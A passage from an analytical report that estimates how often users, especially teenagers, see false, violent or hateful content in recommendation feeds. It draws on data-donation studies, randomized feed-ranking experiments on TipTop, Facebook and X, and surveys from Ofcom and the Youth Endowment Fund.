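Users whose feeds contain little established news can still hear a lot about current events, but they hear it mostly from people without a newsroom's fact-checking. Some of these people are careful, and newsrooms also make mistakes, so knowing the source of a video is a poor substitute for checking its claims.

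### From a topic's false share to a share of the whole feed

To turn the false share of posts on one subject into a share of the whole feed, researchers can multiply it by the subject's share of the feed:

false share of feed = (topic 1's share of feed × false share of topic 1) + (topic 2's share × false share of topic 2) + …

Suppose that 5% of videos are about politics, as in the German feeds, and that a quarter of those are false. False political videos would then make up 5% × 25% = 1.25% of the feed, so someone who watches 90 videos a day would see about one.

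The quarter is an assumption, because nobody has measured what share of the political videos in these German feeds is false. It happens to match the 25% that Science Feedback reported for TikTok, but that figure covers posts on five contested topics, not whole feeds.

The result also depends on how much a person watches. The figure of 90 videos a day comes from Zannettou and colleagues' donors, whose records end in early 2022. The more recent donors in the other studies watched far more, but they were younger and there were fewer of them.

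| Donors | Videos a day | False political videos a day at 1.25% |
|---|---|---|
| Zannettou and colleagues' international sample | 90 (median) | about 1 |
| Danish donors, median age 20 | 381 (average) | about 5 |
| Revealing Reality's seven British teenagers | 708 (average) | about 9 |

Many of these exposures are very short. The British teenagers watched around half or more of their videos for five seconds or less, often too little time to hear a claim.

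The 1.25% covers only politics. The most important omission is health, the largest source of false posts in Science Feedback's October sample. If health videos made up another 5% of the feed and a fifth of them were false, they would add one percentage point, bringing the total to 2.25%. The 5% and the one-fifth are invented, since none of these donation studies reports what share of health videos is false.

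The two shares must also be based on the same definition of the topic. Greenfield and colleagues' American figure of 16.85% includes police footage and videos about race or sexuality. Multiplying it by a quarter gives 4.2%, but that would be a mistake if the quarter came from videos about parties and elections, because the other videos may be false more or less often.

Leaving out advertisements can also change the share of false videos a study reports. Analysis & Numbers searched video descriptions for words such as "ad" and estimated that 18% of the videos in Danish TikTok feeds were advertisements. If a study excluded that many from a feed, a false-video share of 1.25% would rise to about 1.5%, although the user had seen the same false videos.

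Multiplying averages can also give the wrong answer when people who see more political videos also see a higher proportion of false ones. Suppose one user's feed is 1% political and 5% of those videos are false, while another's is 9% political and 45% of those are false. Multiplying the averages, 5% and 25%, gives 1.25%. But false political videos make up 0.05% of the first feed and 4.05% of the second, an average of 2.05%. To avoid this error, researchers need to label each person's videos and calculate each person's false share before averaging.

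### Violence in Danish viewing histories

The Danish study comes closest to measuring violent content in real feeds. Analysis & Numbers drew 1,000 TikTok videos at random from the donated histories and judged 2% of them potentially harmful. Most of these were explicitly violent or discriminatory videos, such as a fight set to unexpected music. The researchers do not say how many were violent, so the violent share could be anything up to about 2%.

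This is far below the 22.5% to 48.6% that Saffari and Pierri found in their test accounts' winter feeds. One reason is that the Danish researchers counted only videos that were explicitly harmful by themselves. They left out most videos about extreme fitness and beauty ideals, even though they considered large numbers of them harmful. Saffari and Pierri's rates, by contrast, include many sexually suggestive videos. The Danish researchers also could not code videos that had disappeared.

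The sample contained only about 20 harmful videos, so with sampling error alone, the true share could be roughly 1% to 3%. At 381 videos a day, 2% would be about eight harmful videos a day. The researchers recruited volunteer donors through schools, youth networks and an online campaign, so these numbers may not apply to other young Danes.

The study also describes one 16-year-old donor's session of 82 videos in February 2025. He watched a clip from a school shooting in the Swedish city of Örebro to the end. A pupil hiding in a toilet had filmed it the day before, and gunshots were audible. Later he watched a video of a fight in a shopping centre twice and quickly skipped footage of a gang shooting in Belgium. TikTok put a warning on the fight video and on an advertisement for Visa, but not on the school shooting clip.

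Three of the 82 videos (3.7%) were violent, but the researchers chose this session as an example and say it is not representative. It shows how violent news can reach a teenager between dance clips and advertisements. It also shows the problem of missing videos, because the video after the shooting clip had been deleted and nobody could tell what it contained.

Revealing Reality's researchers, who have watched recordings of children's feeds for years, say they now see less explicitly harmful content than before, though this is an impression rather than a count. In their records, at least three of the seven teenagers had accounts with an adult's age, including a 14-year-old whose account listed him as 36. Tests that use accounts with a stated age of 13 miss this problem, because protections for minors would not have applied to these teenagers even if the protections worked perfectly on a test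 account.

### Comparing minority users with others

No published data-donation study appears to have labelled false or violent videos and compared how many of them minority users and other users saw. The Danish researchers required donors to give only their age and did not compare ethnic groups. The German project asked for voting preferences, and Wedel and colleagues counted political content without checking whether it was true. Szamely's dissertation combines a survey with donated data from a representative sample of Hungarian internet users, but examines who engages with misinformation, not who sees it.

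Greenfield and colleagues recorded race and collected videos from real feeds, so their method could support a comparison by race, but their sample was too small. About 32 Black participants with 41 videos each would have supplied about 1,300 videos. If 1% were violent, that would be 13 videos, and a few heavy viewers of fights or war footage could account for most of them. Collecting more videos per person would describe those 32 feeds more accurately, but the study would need more participants to show whether the feeds were typical.

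Data donation can supply long viewing histories, and researchers can recruit enough members of each group by paying them. In Szamely's experiments in the United States and Hungary, the size of the payment was the strongest predictor of people's willingness to donate.

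## Experiments that changed the ranking for real users

A viewing record can show that someone saw many violent videos, but not whether the recommender or the person's own taste was responsible. Comparing people who chose different feeds doesn't solve this problem, because the groups may already differ in other ways. In 2023, X (formerly Twitter) offered a ranked feed and a chronological one, which showed posts from followed accounts, newest first. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, found that the 24% of their participants who already used the chronological feed were older, more often white and more often college-educated than the rest. Those differences, rather than the feeds, might explain any difference in opinion between the two groups.

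When researchers assign feeds at random, each group has about the same mix of tastes. Later differences between the groups must come from the feeds or from chance, and chance matters less as the groups grow. Users can still skip, search or close the app, so their tastes influence what they see, but these reactions count as part of the effect of changing the feed. The size of that effect depends on what replaces the usual ranking.

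### An Indian app without personalised ranking

The experiment closest to a test of the For You feed took place in India. For *Hate in the Time of Algorithms*, Kalra (2025) worked with a social media company given the pseudonym TipTop. The app has about 200 million monthly users and gained many of them after India banned TikTok in 2020. Its main screen is a ranked feed like TikTok's, but with images and text as well as videos. Most users follow few accounts and rarely post.

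From 10 February to the end of 2023, TipTop showed about 2 million randomly chosen users posts that were not matched to their tastes. Another 6 million kept their usual feeds for comparison. TipTop's recommender represents each user's tastes as a list of numbers, and the experiment replaced that list every day with random numbers close to the average. Users had accepted such tests in the terms of service but did not know they were in one, so they had no reason to change their behavior because of it.

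Kalra analysed the first month for 231,814 active users of the Hindi version, 63,041 of whom had lost personalised ranking. To find hateful posts, Kalra ran the text of about 20 million posts through Perspective, a Google tool that scores text for toxicity from 0 to 1. In Perspective, a toxic comment is a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable one that is likely to make someone leave a discussion. Kalra counted posts that scored above 0.2 as toxic.

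The study focuses on hostility towards India's Muslim minority, but Perspective also flags sexist and homophobic posts. Kalra therefore repeated the analysis for political posts, where most of the toxic material was anti-Muslim, and again found that users saw and shared less of it. The measure does not cover false claims or violent images without hostile text.

| Average per user in the first month | Personalised feed | Random feed | Change |
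|---|---|---|---|
| Time on the app | 7.1 hours | 4.6 hours | −35% |
| Posts viewed | 246.7 | 211.2 | −14% |
| Toxic posts viewed | 18.8 | 13.8 | −27% |
| Posts shared | 18.4 | 12.0 | −35% |
| Toxic posts shared | 0.47 | 0.38 | −20% |

The estimate for time is the least certain, with a margin of error from about 20% to 52%.

### Why people saw fewer toxic posts

The number of toxic posts a person sees depends on how much they use the app and on what it shows them:

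toxic posts viewed = posts viewed × toxic share of those posts

With personalised ranking, users viewed an average of 246.7 posts, of which 7.6% (18.8 posts) were toxic. With random posts, they viewed 211.2, of which 6.5% (13.8 posts) were toxic. Both the number of posts viewed and the toxic share fell by about 14%, so each accounts for about half of the 27% drop in toxic posts viewed. If the number of posts viewed had not fallen, users would have seen about 16 toxic ones. In the abstract of a later talk, *Algorithmic Drivers of Online Behaviour*, Kalra (2026) attributes the drop mainly to lower use by people with more interest in toxic posts, but in the 2025 figures lower use accounts for only about half of it.

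The same method works for sharing, which on TipTop means sending a post to WhatsApp:

toxic posts shared = toxic posts viewed × proportion of them shared

The proportion of viewed toxic posts that users shared rose from 2.52% to 2.76%, but the number they viewed fell from 18.8 to 13.8. The total shared therefore fell from 0.47 to 0.38 per user. Kalra reports a bigger increase in the proportion, from 4.0% to 4.7%, by calculating it for each user and then averaging.

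The effect of the ranking also depends on the cut-off for calling a post "toxic". At the 0.2 cut-off, Perspective's F1 score against student raters' labels for a sample of posts was only 0.39, so many of the posts it flagged were not hateful, or it missed many that were, or both. At a cut-off of 0.3, toxic posts made up 3% of personalised feeds, and random ranking reduced that by only 0.14 percentage points. At 0.4, they made up about 0.3%, and random ranking slightly increased the share. This reversal suggests that personalised ranking raised exposure to mildly hostile posts more than to the most hostile ones, although Kalra describes the results as consistent across cut-offs.

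### Users with a prior taste for toxic posts

Averages don't show the large differences between users. Kalra sorted people into fifths by the toxic share of their feeds in December 2022, before the experiment. The table shows what each fifth saw with personalised ranking and how random ranking changed it.

| Earlier toxic exposure | All posts viewed | Change | Toxic posts viewed | Change | Change in toxic posts shared |
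|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | 227 | none | 9.6 | +35% | none |
| Second | 272 | −6% | 15.0 | +5% | −9% |
| Middle | 305 | −17% | 21.2 | −24% | −16% |
| Fourth | 325 | −14% | 28.0 | −33% | −27% |
| Highest fifth | 329 | −23% | 37.6 | −49% | −34% |

Personalised ranking had reduced how often the lowest fifth of users saw toxic posts, which they did not seem to want. Without it, they saw about three more toxic posts a month but did not share more of them. They viewed about as many posts in total but spent about a quarter less time on the app. The highest fifth saw half as many toxic posts as before and viewed 23% fewer posts overall. They shared fewer toxic posts in total, but they shared 5.0% of those they saw, up from 3.4%.

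Kalra concludes that people with a taste for toxic posts seek them out when the recommender stops supplying them, but the evidence that they search for them is weak. People who lost personalised ranking searched more, but posts found by searching made up only 0.01% of all posts viewed, and the increase was not clearly larger in the highest fifth. Someone who likes to send a few such posts to friends each month would also share a higher proportion of them when fewer appeared, even without looking for more.

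Some of these users may have turned to other apps. In a survey of 8,387 participants after the experiment, those who had earlier been exposed to more toxic posts reported spending extra time on other video apps if they had lost personalised ranking. The result fell just short of the usual standard for statistical significance (p = 0.06). If these users found similar posts on those apps, their total exposure fell by less than TipTop's records suggest.

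Kalra also estimated how strongly the feed influences what people share, using a model that combines the feed with the user's own taste:

toxic share of posts shared = (toxic share of feed)^0.16 × (user's own taste)^0.84

According to this model, halving the toxic share of someone's feed would reduce the toxic share of what they pass on by only about 10%, because 0.5^0.16 is about 0.9. The model uses what people shared before the experiment to estimate their tastes, and it treats those tastes as fixed. The estimate also covers only one month, so it could miss a slower change in what people find acceptable.

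The survey found no difference in political attitudes between the groups, and it was large enough to rule out gaps of about five percentage points. But the published questions were about a wealth tax, redistribution and affirmative action, so they are a weak test of whether hostility towards Muslims changed.

Random ranking stopped matching posts of every kind to people's tastes, including greetings and romantic posts as well as toxic ones, so the removal of hate does not by itself explain the drop in time spent. *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (2026) reports two trials on Nextdoor, a social network for neighbourhoods, that made offensive posts less visible but kept personalised ranking. Each trial had 100,000 participants, and the paper found no change in what users did, including how often they visited. Kalra cites an earlier experiment on toxic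 content whose results for usage were closer to those on TipTop, so the drop may depend on the platform and on which posts disappear.

### Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 election

Before these studies, the best-known experiments were those academics ran with Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, during the 2020 US presidential election. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) replaced the ranked feed with a chronological one for a random group of consenting users.

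On Facebook, these users saw over two thirds more content from untrustworthy sources but about half as much uncivil content. Political and untrustworthy content also increased on Instagram, according to Princeton SPIA (2023). Users spent less time on both platforms, but their political knowledge and polarisation did not change measurably.

The technology newsletter Platformer's *How Facebook does (and doesn’t) shape our political views* offers an explanation for the increase in untrustworthy content with the chronological feed. Meta's algorithm ranks sources lower if they repeatedly share misinformation, and a chronological feed has no such penalty. In a companion experiment, the researchers removed reshared posts. People saw less news from untrustworthy sources but more uncivil content, the reverse of what happened with the chronological feed. A change that reduces false information can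 therefore increase hostility, so a single "harmful content" figure could hide both effects.

The two-thirds increase probably overstates the usual difference between the feeds. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) point out in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that Meta made temporary emergency changes to Facebook's ranking after the election to limit false claims of voter fraud. The experiment was still running, so for part of it the comparison group's ranked feed had stronger protection than normal.

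Two other experiments from the same election changed the sources people saw:

- For *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan and colleagues reduced content from politically like-minded sources by about a third for 23,377 Facebook users. These users saw less uncivil language, but there was no measurable effect on eight attitudes, including belief in false claims.
- For *Untrustworthy Sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020* (2026), researchers removed about 70% of the content that participants would have seen from sources that repeatedly publish misinformation. Over several months, this too had no measurable effect on attitudes.

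The second result is weaker evidence than it seems that false content is harmless. The average user saw little from untrustworthy sources to begin with. If such sources supplied 2% of a feed, a 70% cut would change only 1.4% of it. Exposure was also highly concentrated in a small group of users, so an average over all users could hide an effect on that group. *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026), a commentary from the University of Technology Sydney, calls the study the most rigorous yet but warns that platforms may use it to clear themselves of blame.

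### Experiments on X

Long before its sale to Elon Musk, Twitter began testing its ranking by keeping a randomly chosen group, including nearly 2 million daily active accounts, on a chronological feed. In *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (2021), Huszár and colleagues used this group to show that ranking amplified the mainstream right more than the mainstream left in six of seven countries. They did not measure how many of the posts were false.

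*Lower Quantity, Higher Quality* (2024) comes closer to answering that question. Participants used a ranked feed and a chronological feed for a week each. The ranked feed contained less news, but from somewhat more reliable sources. Like the Facebook study, it found that ranking reduced the share of unreliable sources compared with chronological order.

In the summer of 2023, Gauthier and colleagues ran their experiment without X's cooperation. They randomly assigned 4,965 American users to the ranked or the chronological feed for about seven weeks and paid them to stay on it. Because some participants had been using the ranked feed and others the chronological one, the researchers could test the effect of turning ranking on separately from that of turning it off.

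Turning on the ranked feed moved opinions to the right. Compared with people who stayed on the chronological feed, those who switched to the ranked one were 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable (margin of error 0.8 to 10.2) and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president positively. An index of all the attitudes rose by 0.12 standard deviations, a small effect. Turning ranking off had no detectable effect on these attitudes.

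Gauthier and colleagues attribute the difference to the accounts people followed during the experiment. The ranked feed led some of them to follow conservative activists, and a chronological feed also shows posts from followed accounts. People who had used the ranked feed for years would therefore keep seeing such accounts after turning it off. This could also explain why the Meta experiments, which only turned ranking off, found no political effects. But people had chosen their own feeds before the experiment, so those who had been using the chronological feed may simply have reacted differently.

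The researchers also recorded the first 100 posts that some participants would see in each feed. News organisations supplied 26.7% of the posts in the chronological feed and 11.3% in the ranked one, while political activists supplied 21.5% in the chronological feed and 27.3% in the ranked one. Fewer news posts could mean less violent footage or fewer checked facts, but the study did not measure either.

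Another team kept X's ranked feed but moved certain posts down for some people and up for others. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024), later published in *Science*, used a browser extension and a language model to find and move posts that expressed partisan hostility or support for undemocratic practices. These posts made up 10.6% of participants' feeds on average, or about 17 of the 158 posts they viewed each day.

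The study had 1,256 participants during the 2024 presidential campaign. According to Tech Policy Press' *Algorithms Shift Polarization. Why Does Policy Still Miss the Real Problem?*, a week of reduced exposure to hostile posts made people feel 2.11 degrees warmer towards the opposing party on a 100-point scale, and increased exposure made them feel 2.48 degrees colder. The researchers measured feelings only during the week and shortly afterwards, so the effect might fade. Still, the result shows that hostile posts can change how people feel about a group even when replacing the whole ranking has no detectable effect.

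### Which results carry over to a short-video feed

A chronological feed on Facebook or X shows the latest posts from people and organisations the user has chosen. Many TikTok users follow few accounts, so a chronological feed there would either leave them with very little to watch or show them the newest uploads from millions of strangers. The 2020 figures for untrustworthy and uncivil content probably do not apply to TikTok, because they depend on users' networks and on Meta's own penalties for unreliable sources.

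The mechanism Gauthier and colleagues propose should also be weaker on TikTok, where test accounts' feeds responded more to watch time than to follows. But viewing history could have a similar lasting effect. If someone watches several hostile videos, the recommender may keep showing them more after their original reason for watching has passed.

Moving down selected posts should transfer better, since it does not depend on whom a user follows. But it requires reliably identifying those posts, which is harder for video than for text. Northwestern University's *Researchers found that diversifying social feeds cut exposure to toxic content* (2026) describes an experiment on Bluesky, a social network similar to X, in which 2,000 Americans used one of three feeds for eight weeks. The feed that moved down toxic posts and very frequent posters reduced toxic content while preserving people's enjoyment.

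Kalra's results should carry over best to TikTok, because TipTop's users also depend on recommended posts from strangers. Personalisation gives more toxic posts to people who engage with them and fewer to people who don't, and removing it makes people use the app less. That general pattern is more likely to hold elsewhere than the percentages. TipTop has an unusual mix of greetings, religious images and posts made for WhatsApp, so the average share of toxic posts could be very different in a German or American feed.

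A short-video recommender can also learn from the experiment. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, studied a short-video platform's campaign that used "sleep reminders" to discourage late-night viewing. Late-night use instead rose by 14.75%, and the increase lasted for weeks after the campaign. The researchers explain that people liked the promoted videos more than the recommender had predicted, so it began showing more like them. A warning or a batch of corrective videos could also change later recommendations, and a one-day test would miss that change.

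All these experiments changed the feed for only some users, while creators continued to make videos for everyone else. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* describes this limit of the Meta studies, since ranking may also affect what people post. If TikTok stopped rewarding hostile videos for all users, creators might make fewer of them, and exposure could fall by more than an experiment on 1% of users would predict.

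### Effects on minority users

None of these experiments has a main result for racial, ethnic, religious, sexual or gender minorities. Gauthier and colleagues say their sample is too small to test reliably for differences between groups. The political effects appeared among the 1,206 people who were using the chronological feed when they entered the study, and only about 18% of them, or some 217, were not white. With so few people, the margin of error on the question about Trump would be about 11 percentage points either way, twice the effect in the whole group.

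Kalra's sample is large enough to study a small minority, but the paper has no results by users' religion. TipTop's data on users include their location, gender, age and language. The experiment therefore measured how many anti-Muslim posts users saw, but not how many of those users were Muslim.

Personalised ranking might have protected Muslim users who avoided such posts. They might have been in the lowest fifth, whose exposure to toxic posts rose by 35% when they lost personalised ranking. But when Kalra counted only political posts, which included most of the anti-Muslim material, exposure in the lowest fifth did not rise. Muslim users might also have watched hostile posts closely out of alarm, and so received more of them. Researchers could check both possibilities by asking a sample of participants for their religion and linking the answers to the viewing records.

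## Surveys of how many people recall seeing false or violent content

Surveying thousands of people about what they remember seeing online costs much less than collecting their viewing records, and surveys include people who would never donate those records. The answers measure reach, meaning how many people saw the content at all, and usually cover everything people saw online, including short-video feeds, messages and games. The share of teenagers who report seeing violence ranges from about 10% to 70% across surveys.

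### British children before and after new safety duties

Since 25 July 2025, the UK's Online Safety Act has required online services to protect children from harmful content. Ofcom, the communications regulator, surveyed children aged 11 to 17 before and after these duties began (*Children's Online Experiences*, 2026). In March and April 2025, 70% of 1,396 children recalled seeing or hearing at least one kind of harmful content in the previous four weeks. In November and December, 73% of 1,625 did. A three-point difference between samples of this size could easily arise by chance.

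The children chose from a list of harms that the regulator took from the Act. The table shows how many recalled encountering each kind in the later survey.

| Kind of content | Share of 11–17s who recalled it |
|---|---|
| Bullying | 62% |
| Hateful content | 51% |
| Dangerous stunts and challenges | 30% |
| Harmful substances | 26% |
| Violent content | 24% |
| Eating disorders or extreme exercise | 23% |
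| Suicide or self-harm | 14% |
| Pornography | 11% |

Much of the 73% comes from bullying, which includes spoiling other people's online games and leaving them out of chats. The list has no item for false information. The figure for violent content, 24%, had hardly changed since the spring. This category covers serious violence towards another person, encouragement of such violence, and serious injuries that someone else caused. It may also include animal cruelty, which Ofcom lists under violence but sometimes reports separately.

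Ofcom also asked children, without showing them a list, whether they had seen anything inappropriate that made them feel upset, scared or uncomfortable. The share who said yes fell from 29% to 24%. Ofcom suggests that the worst material may have become less common, but warns that children may misremember what they saw and how they felt. About three times as many children recalled something when they saw the list. The list probably reminded them of things they had forgotten, and the question that used it also covered things that had not upset them.

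Ofcom expects children to interpret the list the same way in each survey, which would make changes between surveys more reliable than the rate in any single survey. That is reasonable, but publicity about the new law could have made children more likely to call something harmful. A steady rate also does not show that the duties failed, because exposure might have risen without them.

Ofcom published its *Report on content harmful to children* (2026) in October, its first under a duty to report at least every three years. According to EconoTimes' *Ofcom Finds No Significant Change in UK Children's Exposure to Harmful Content* (2026), the share of children exposed to harmful content did not change significantly in the first nine months of the duties. That share could stay the same even if each child saw far fewer harmful videos.

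### How many children saw harmful content on TikTok and in their feeds

Ofcom reports that, among 11- to 17-year-olds who had seen harmful content, 53% saw it on TikTok and 35% saw it while scrolling through a feed. Since 73% of all children in this age group had seen harmful content, about 39% of the whole group had seen it on TikTok. The results for individual apps also give 39%, since 65% of children used TikTok and 60% of those users recalled seeing harmful content there.

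Of the children who saw harmful content, 53% named TikTok as one of the places they saw it. That was 9 percentage points higher than in the spring, according to a summary of the data by the Lisbon Council, a think tank. As a share of all children, it was a rise from about 31% to 39%, although the total who saw harmful content anywhere barely changed. TikTok leads the list partly because so many children use it. Users of X were just as likely as TikTok users to recall harmful content on the app (61%), but only 14% of children used X.

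The 35% figure for feeds comes from follow-up questions about one kind of content and the service where the child last saw it. A child who had seen a fight in a feed, but last saw bullying in the comments, might not be counted, so the figure probably understates how many children saw any harmful content in a feed. Among children who answered about TikTok, 57% said they had been scrolling through their feed, compared with 51% for Instagram and 24% for YouTube. Across all services, only 1% of children said they had searched for the content.

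Ofcom gives these routes for harmful content as a whole, not for violence separately. In its interviews, a 17-year-old boy described a video of the killing of the American activist Charlie Kirk that showed the bullet hitting him. The boy later saw the same video in his TikTok feed and did not report it. A 16-year-old boy saw a video on Instagram Reels of a man dying in a car crash. Both boys belonged to a panel of 18 children whom researchers chose because they were active online, so their accounts cannot show how common such videos are.

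TikTok and YouTube told the regulator their feeds are "already safe for children", according to STV News' *Some big tech ‘still failing to take action on children’s safety’*. The survey casts doubt on this but cannot show how many of the videos broke the companies' rules, because the researchers had only the children's answers.

### Fights, threats and weapons in England and Wales

The Youth Endowment Fund, a charity that works to prevent violence among young people, has surveyed teenagers specifically about violence. Its report *Children, violence and vulnerability 2024* covers 10,387 teenagers aged 13 to 17, and *Posting, protests and polarisation* covers 10,835 surveyed a year later. In both surveys, 70% said they had seen real-life violence on social media in the past 12 months.

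| Seen on social media in the past 12 months | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Any real-life violence | 70% | 70% |
| Fights involving young people | 56% | 55% |
| Threats to beat up young people | 43% | 41% |
| Young people carrying, promoting or using weapons | 35% | 34% |
| Glorifying attacks on young people | 29% | 26% |
| Sexually violent content or threats | 27% | 25% |

The total was 60% in 2023. The charity says the increase may not be real, because it changed its survey company and some of its methods before the 2024 survey.

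In 2024 the charity asked teenagers to leave out anything from the news, films or television and to think of people they knew, friends of friends or people in their area. Teenagers who followed this instruction would have left out a video like that of Kirk's killing. But those who mostly watch strangers' videos may not know where a fight took place, and some probably counted fights from elsewhere.

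TikTok was again the app that teenagers named most often. In 2024, 44% of its users had seen violence there, compared with 43% of X users, 33% of Facebook users, 32% of Snapchat users and 31% of Instagram users. Those TikTok users make up 30% of all teenagers, less than half of the 70% who had seen violence somewhere. The 70% also includes teenagers who saw it on messaging apps such as WhatsApp, where friends send each other clips without a recommender.

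Of the teenagers who had seen violence, 50% had seen it on someone else's profile or feed, 35% had received it directly from someone, and 25% said the platform had promoted it, for example on the For You page. Only 6% had looked for it. The 25% is about 18% of all teenagers. It may understate the role of recommenders, because a stranger's fight video in the For You feed could fit either "someone else's profile or feed" or "promoted by the platform". Viewers also can't see why a video has appeared.

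Of the teenagers in the survey who had seen weapons on social media, 80% (about 28% of all teenagers) said it made them feel less safe in their area, and 39% (about 14% of all teenagers) said it made them more likely to carry a weapon. The teenagers were reporting their own beliefs about what caused these reactions, and they may be mistaken. A teenager in an area with a lot of knife crime may feel unsafe because of the crime and also see more weapons online because local people post them.

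The Youth Endowment Fund suggests that social media may increase fear by making weapons seem more common than they are. About 12% of all teenagers had seen large "zombie" knives or machetes online, but only 1% said they carried one. Such a gap is to be expected, since thousands of people can watch a video of one person with a machete.

In the 2025 survey, 16% of teenagers who had seen violence online said they had committed violence in the past year, compared with 13% of all teenagers. These figures imply a rate of roughly 6% among those who had seen none. Seeing violence online could encourage some teenagers to fight, but teenagers who fight are also more likely to have friends who film and share fights.

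The Youth Endowment Fund also reports that 82% of teenagers had seen posts in the past year about harming particular groups, most often migrants (56%) or people of a certain ethnicity or skin colour (55%). The category is broad. It covers emotional as well as physical harm and any post "discussing" it, so a teenager could count a post that condemned an attack on migrants as well as one that called for one.

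### Why an American survey found 10.5%

*Measurement of American adolescents' experiences of online harms* (Lee, Lim and colleagues, 2026) reports a much lower rate. In a survey of 482 Americans aged 13 to 17, conducted between February and December 2025, 10.5% said they had seen violent imagery online in the past four weeks. Sampling error alone could move this figure by about three percentage points either way, far too little to explain the gap with 70%.

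| Survey | Ages and country | Period | What counted as violence | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Youth Endowment Fund, 2024 | 13–17, England and Wales | 12 months | Fights, threats, weapons and other acts, excluding news | 70% |
| Ofcom, late 2025 | 11–17, UK | 4 weeks | Serious violence or injuries | 24% |
| Lee and colleagues, 2025 | 13–17, US | 4 weeks | Violent imagery | 10.5% |

The recall period could explain a large part of the difference. A year contains 13 four-week periods. If a new random 10.5% of teenagers saw violence in each period, the share who saw it at least once in a year would be 1 − 0.895¹³, or 76%, which is higher than the British figure. But if the same teenagers saw violence in every period, the yearly share would still be 10.5%. The true figure must lie between the two. People also forget some of what they saw months ago.

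The results also depend on which acts a survey lists. The Youth Endowment Fund counted threats to beat someone up, which need not involve any violent images. A question about fights alone would have produced 56% instead of 70%. Each extra item also gives people another chance to remember something. A teenager asked only about "violent imagery" may think of killings and forget a scuffle outside a school.

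Both surveys used a four-week period, so wording probably explains some of the difference between 24% and 10.5% as well. The countries and samples also differ. Lee and colleagues used a panel recruited by random selection, whereas both British organisations surveyed children online. The Youth Endowment Fund warns that the teenagers who chose to answer may differ from those who did not.

Differences between countries cannot fully explain the variation, because results also vary among British surveys. Internet Matters' *November 2024 tracker survey* found that only 18% of vulnerable children and 12% of other children had come across violent content. Results for broader measures vary too. Holyrood's *Over half of children experience 'harmful' content online* reports British government research in which just over half of children had seen or interacted with content not meant for them in the past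 three months. The regulator's figure was higher, at 73%, even though it covered a period only about a third as long.

eSafety's *How common is exposure to content associated with harm among children* reports that almost three in four Australians aged 10 to 17 had seen content associated with harm. This is close to the British 73%, but the two figures measure different things, because the Australian regulator's category includes sexist content, fight videos and content that encourages unhealthy eating.

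Lee and colleagues also found that only 1.6% of the American teenagers, about eight of the 482 sampled, had seen violent imagery offline. The figures count teenagers rather than incidents, and people see most images on screens, so the difference between the online and offline figures doesn't mean that teenagers see six or seven times as much violence online as in person.

### What people see but don't remember

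The survey figures for violence are hard to reconcile with the shares of violent videos that researchers have found in feeds. Suppose every British child watched 90 videos a day, or 2,520 in four weeks, and serious violence was spread evenly among them. If only 24% of children saw any, about one video in 9,000 would contain it. But in the feeds of Eltaher and colleagues' test accounts, between 1% and 5% of videos were violent.

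Part of the gap comes from definitions, because researchers studying feeds might count a mild scuffle that a child would not call "serious" violence. Part may come from a small group of children seeing most of the violent videos. Some must also come from forgetting. After seeing harmful content, 47% of the children in the regulator's survey ignored it or scrolled past. A viewing record would include a fight that someone skipped after one second, but few people would remember it three weeks later.

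People can also report a video they saw two months ago as one they saw in the past four weeks. This is more likely with a shocking video, because people remember it well but not when they saw it. Surveys may therefore exaggerate how many people saw an extreme video in a given month, while missing much of the milder violence that people saw but forgot.

### Asking about discomfort instead of exposure

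Some surveys ask whether content bothered people, which produces a different count from asking whether they saw it. As part of a study of Douyin and Kwai, Zhou and colleagues surveyed 683 Chinese teenagers aged 12 to 17. Most had encountered various kinds of harmful content, but many of them reported no discomfort. A survey that asked only about upsetting videos would have missed those teenagers.

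Zhou and colleagues see this as a sign that teenagers have come to regard harmful content as normal. But many of the videos may have been mild, or the teenagers may not have wanted to admit to being upset. The number exposed can be high even though the same researchers found a low share of harmful videos in the feeds, because most heavy users see even rare kinds of video.

Only 30% to 41% of the teenagers had turned on Youth Mode, the apps' restricted version of the feed, which blocked all the harmful videos in the researchers' tests. Most of the others thought it unnecessary or too restrictive.

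Surveys of American adults also tend to ask about bad experiences. *How negative experiences on social media changed in the last 12 months* uses the Neely Social Media Index, a repeated national survey of whether people have witnessed or experienced something on each platform that affected them negatively in the past 28 days. In March 2023, one in three adults reported this on at least one platform. A year later, 26.75% did.

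Among TikTok users, the rate fell by about a third over that year. Rates also fell on Facebook, Reddit and the neighbourhood network Nextdoor, but not on Instagram or X. More than one in five X users reported a negative experience, the highest rate of any platform. For almost every topic in the survey, including politics, crime and health, TikTok was still one of the four worst platforms, along with X, Facebook and Instagram.

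These rates depend on current events and users' opinions as well as on what platforms show. In 2023 people mentioned a school shooting in Nashville, and a year later the war in Gaza. Some complained about misinformation, some about intolerance of transgender people and others about "the woke left". Two users could therefore see the same video, and only one of them might report a negative experience.

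Answering the survey repeatedly could also change people's answers. Those who report a bad experience have to answer more questions, so they may learn to say no. The index's researchers consider this unlikely to explain the decline, because rates did not fall on every platform and people who reported a bad experience once were more likely to do so again.

A more recent survey, Verasight's *How often people see unwanted or harmful content while scrolling* (2026), covers only short-video apps. The polling company surveyed 1,000 American adults in May 2026, and 52% said they came across "unwanted or emotionally harmful material" at least sometimes when scrolling. The figure was 58% after excluding the 11% who did not use such apps. About 20% of all adults surveyed chose "frequently" or "always".

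The question covers the right apps but doesn't clearly specify the kind of content. An annoying advertisement is unwanted, and a sad but accurate news report might be emotionally harmful, so the 52% cannot measure either violence or false information. "Sometimes" could also mean a video a day to one person and a video a month to another.

### Why a belief about seeing false information is a poor measure

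Ofcom, the British regulator, surveys more than 7,000 internet users twice a year about good and bad experiences online, including possible harms. The survey's page, *Experiences of using online services* (2024), lists the latest results, from April 2026. The minimum age rose from 13 to 18 in 2025, so excluding under-18s could explain part of any change from earlier years. In 2023 Ofcom withdrew a whole round of data after finding questionnaire errors that affected the measures of harmful content.

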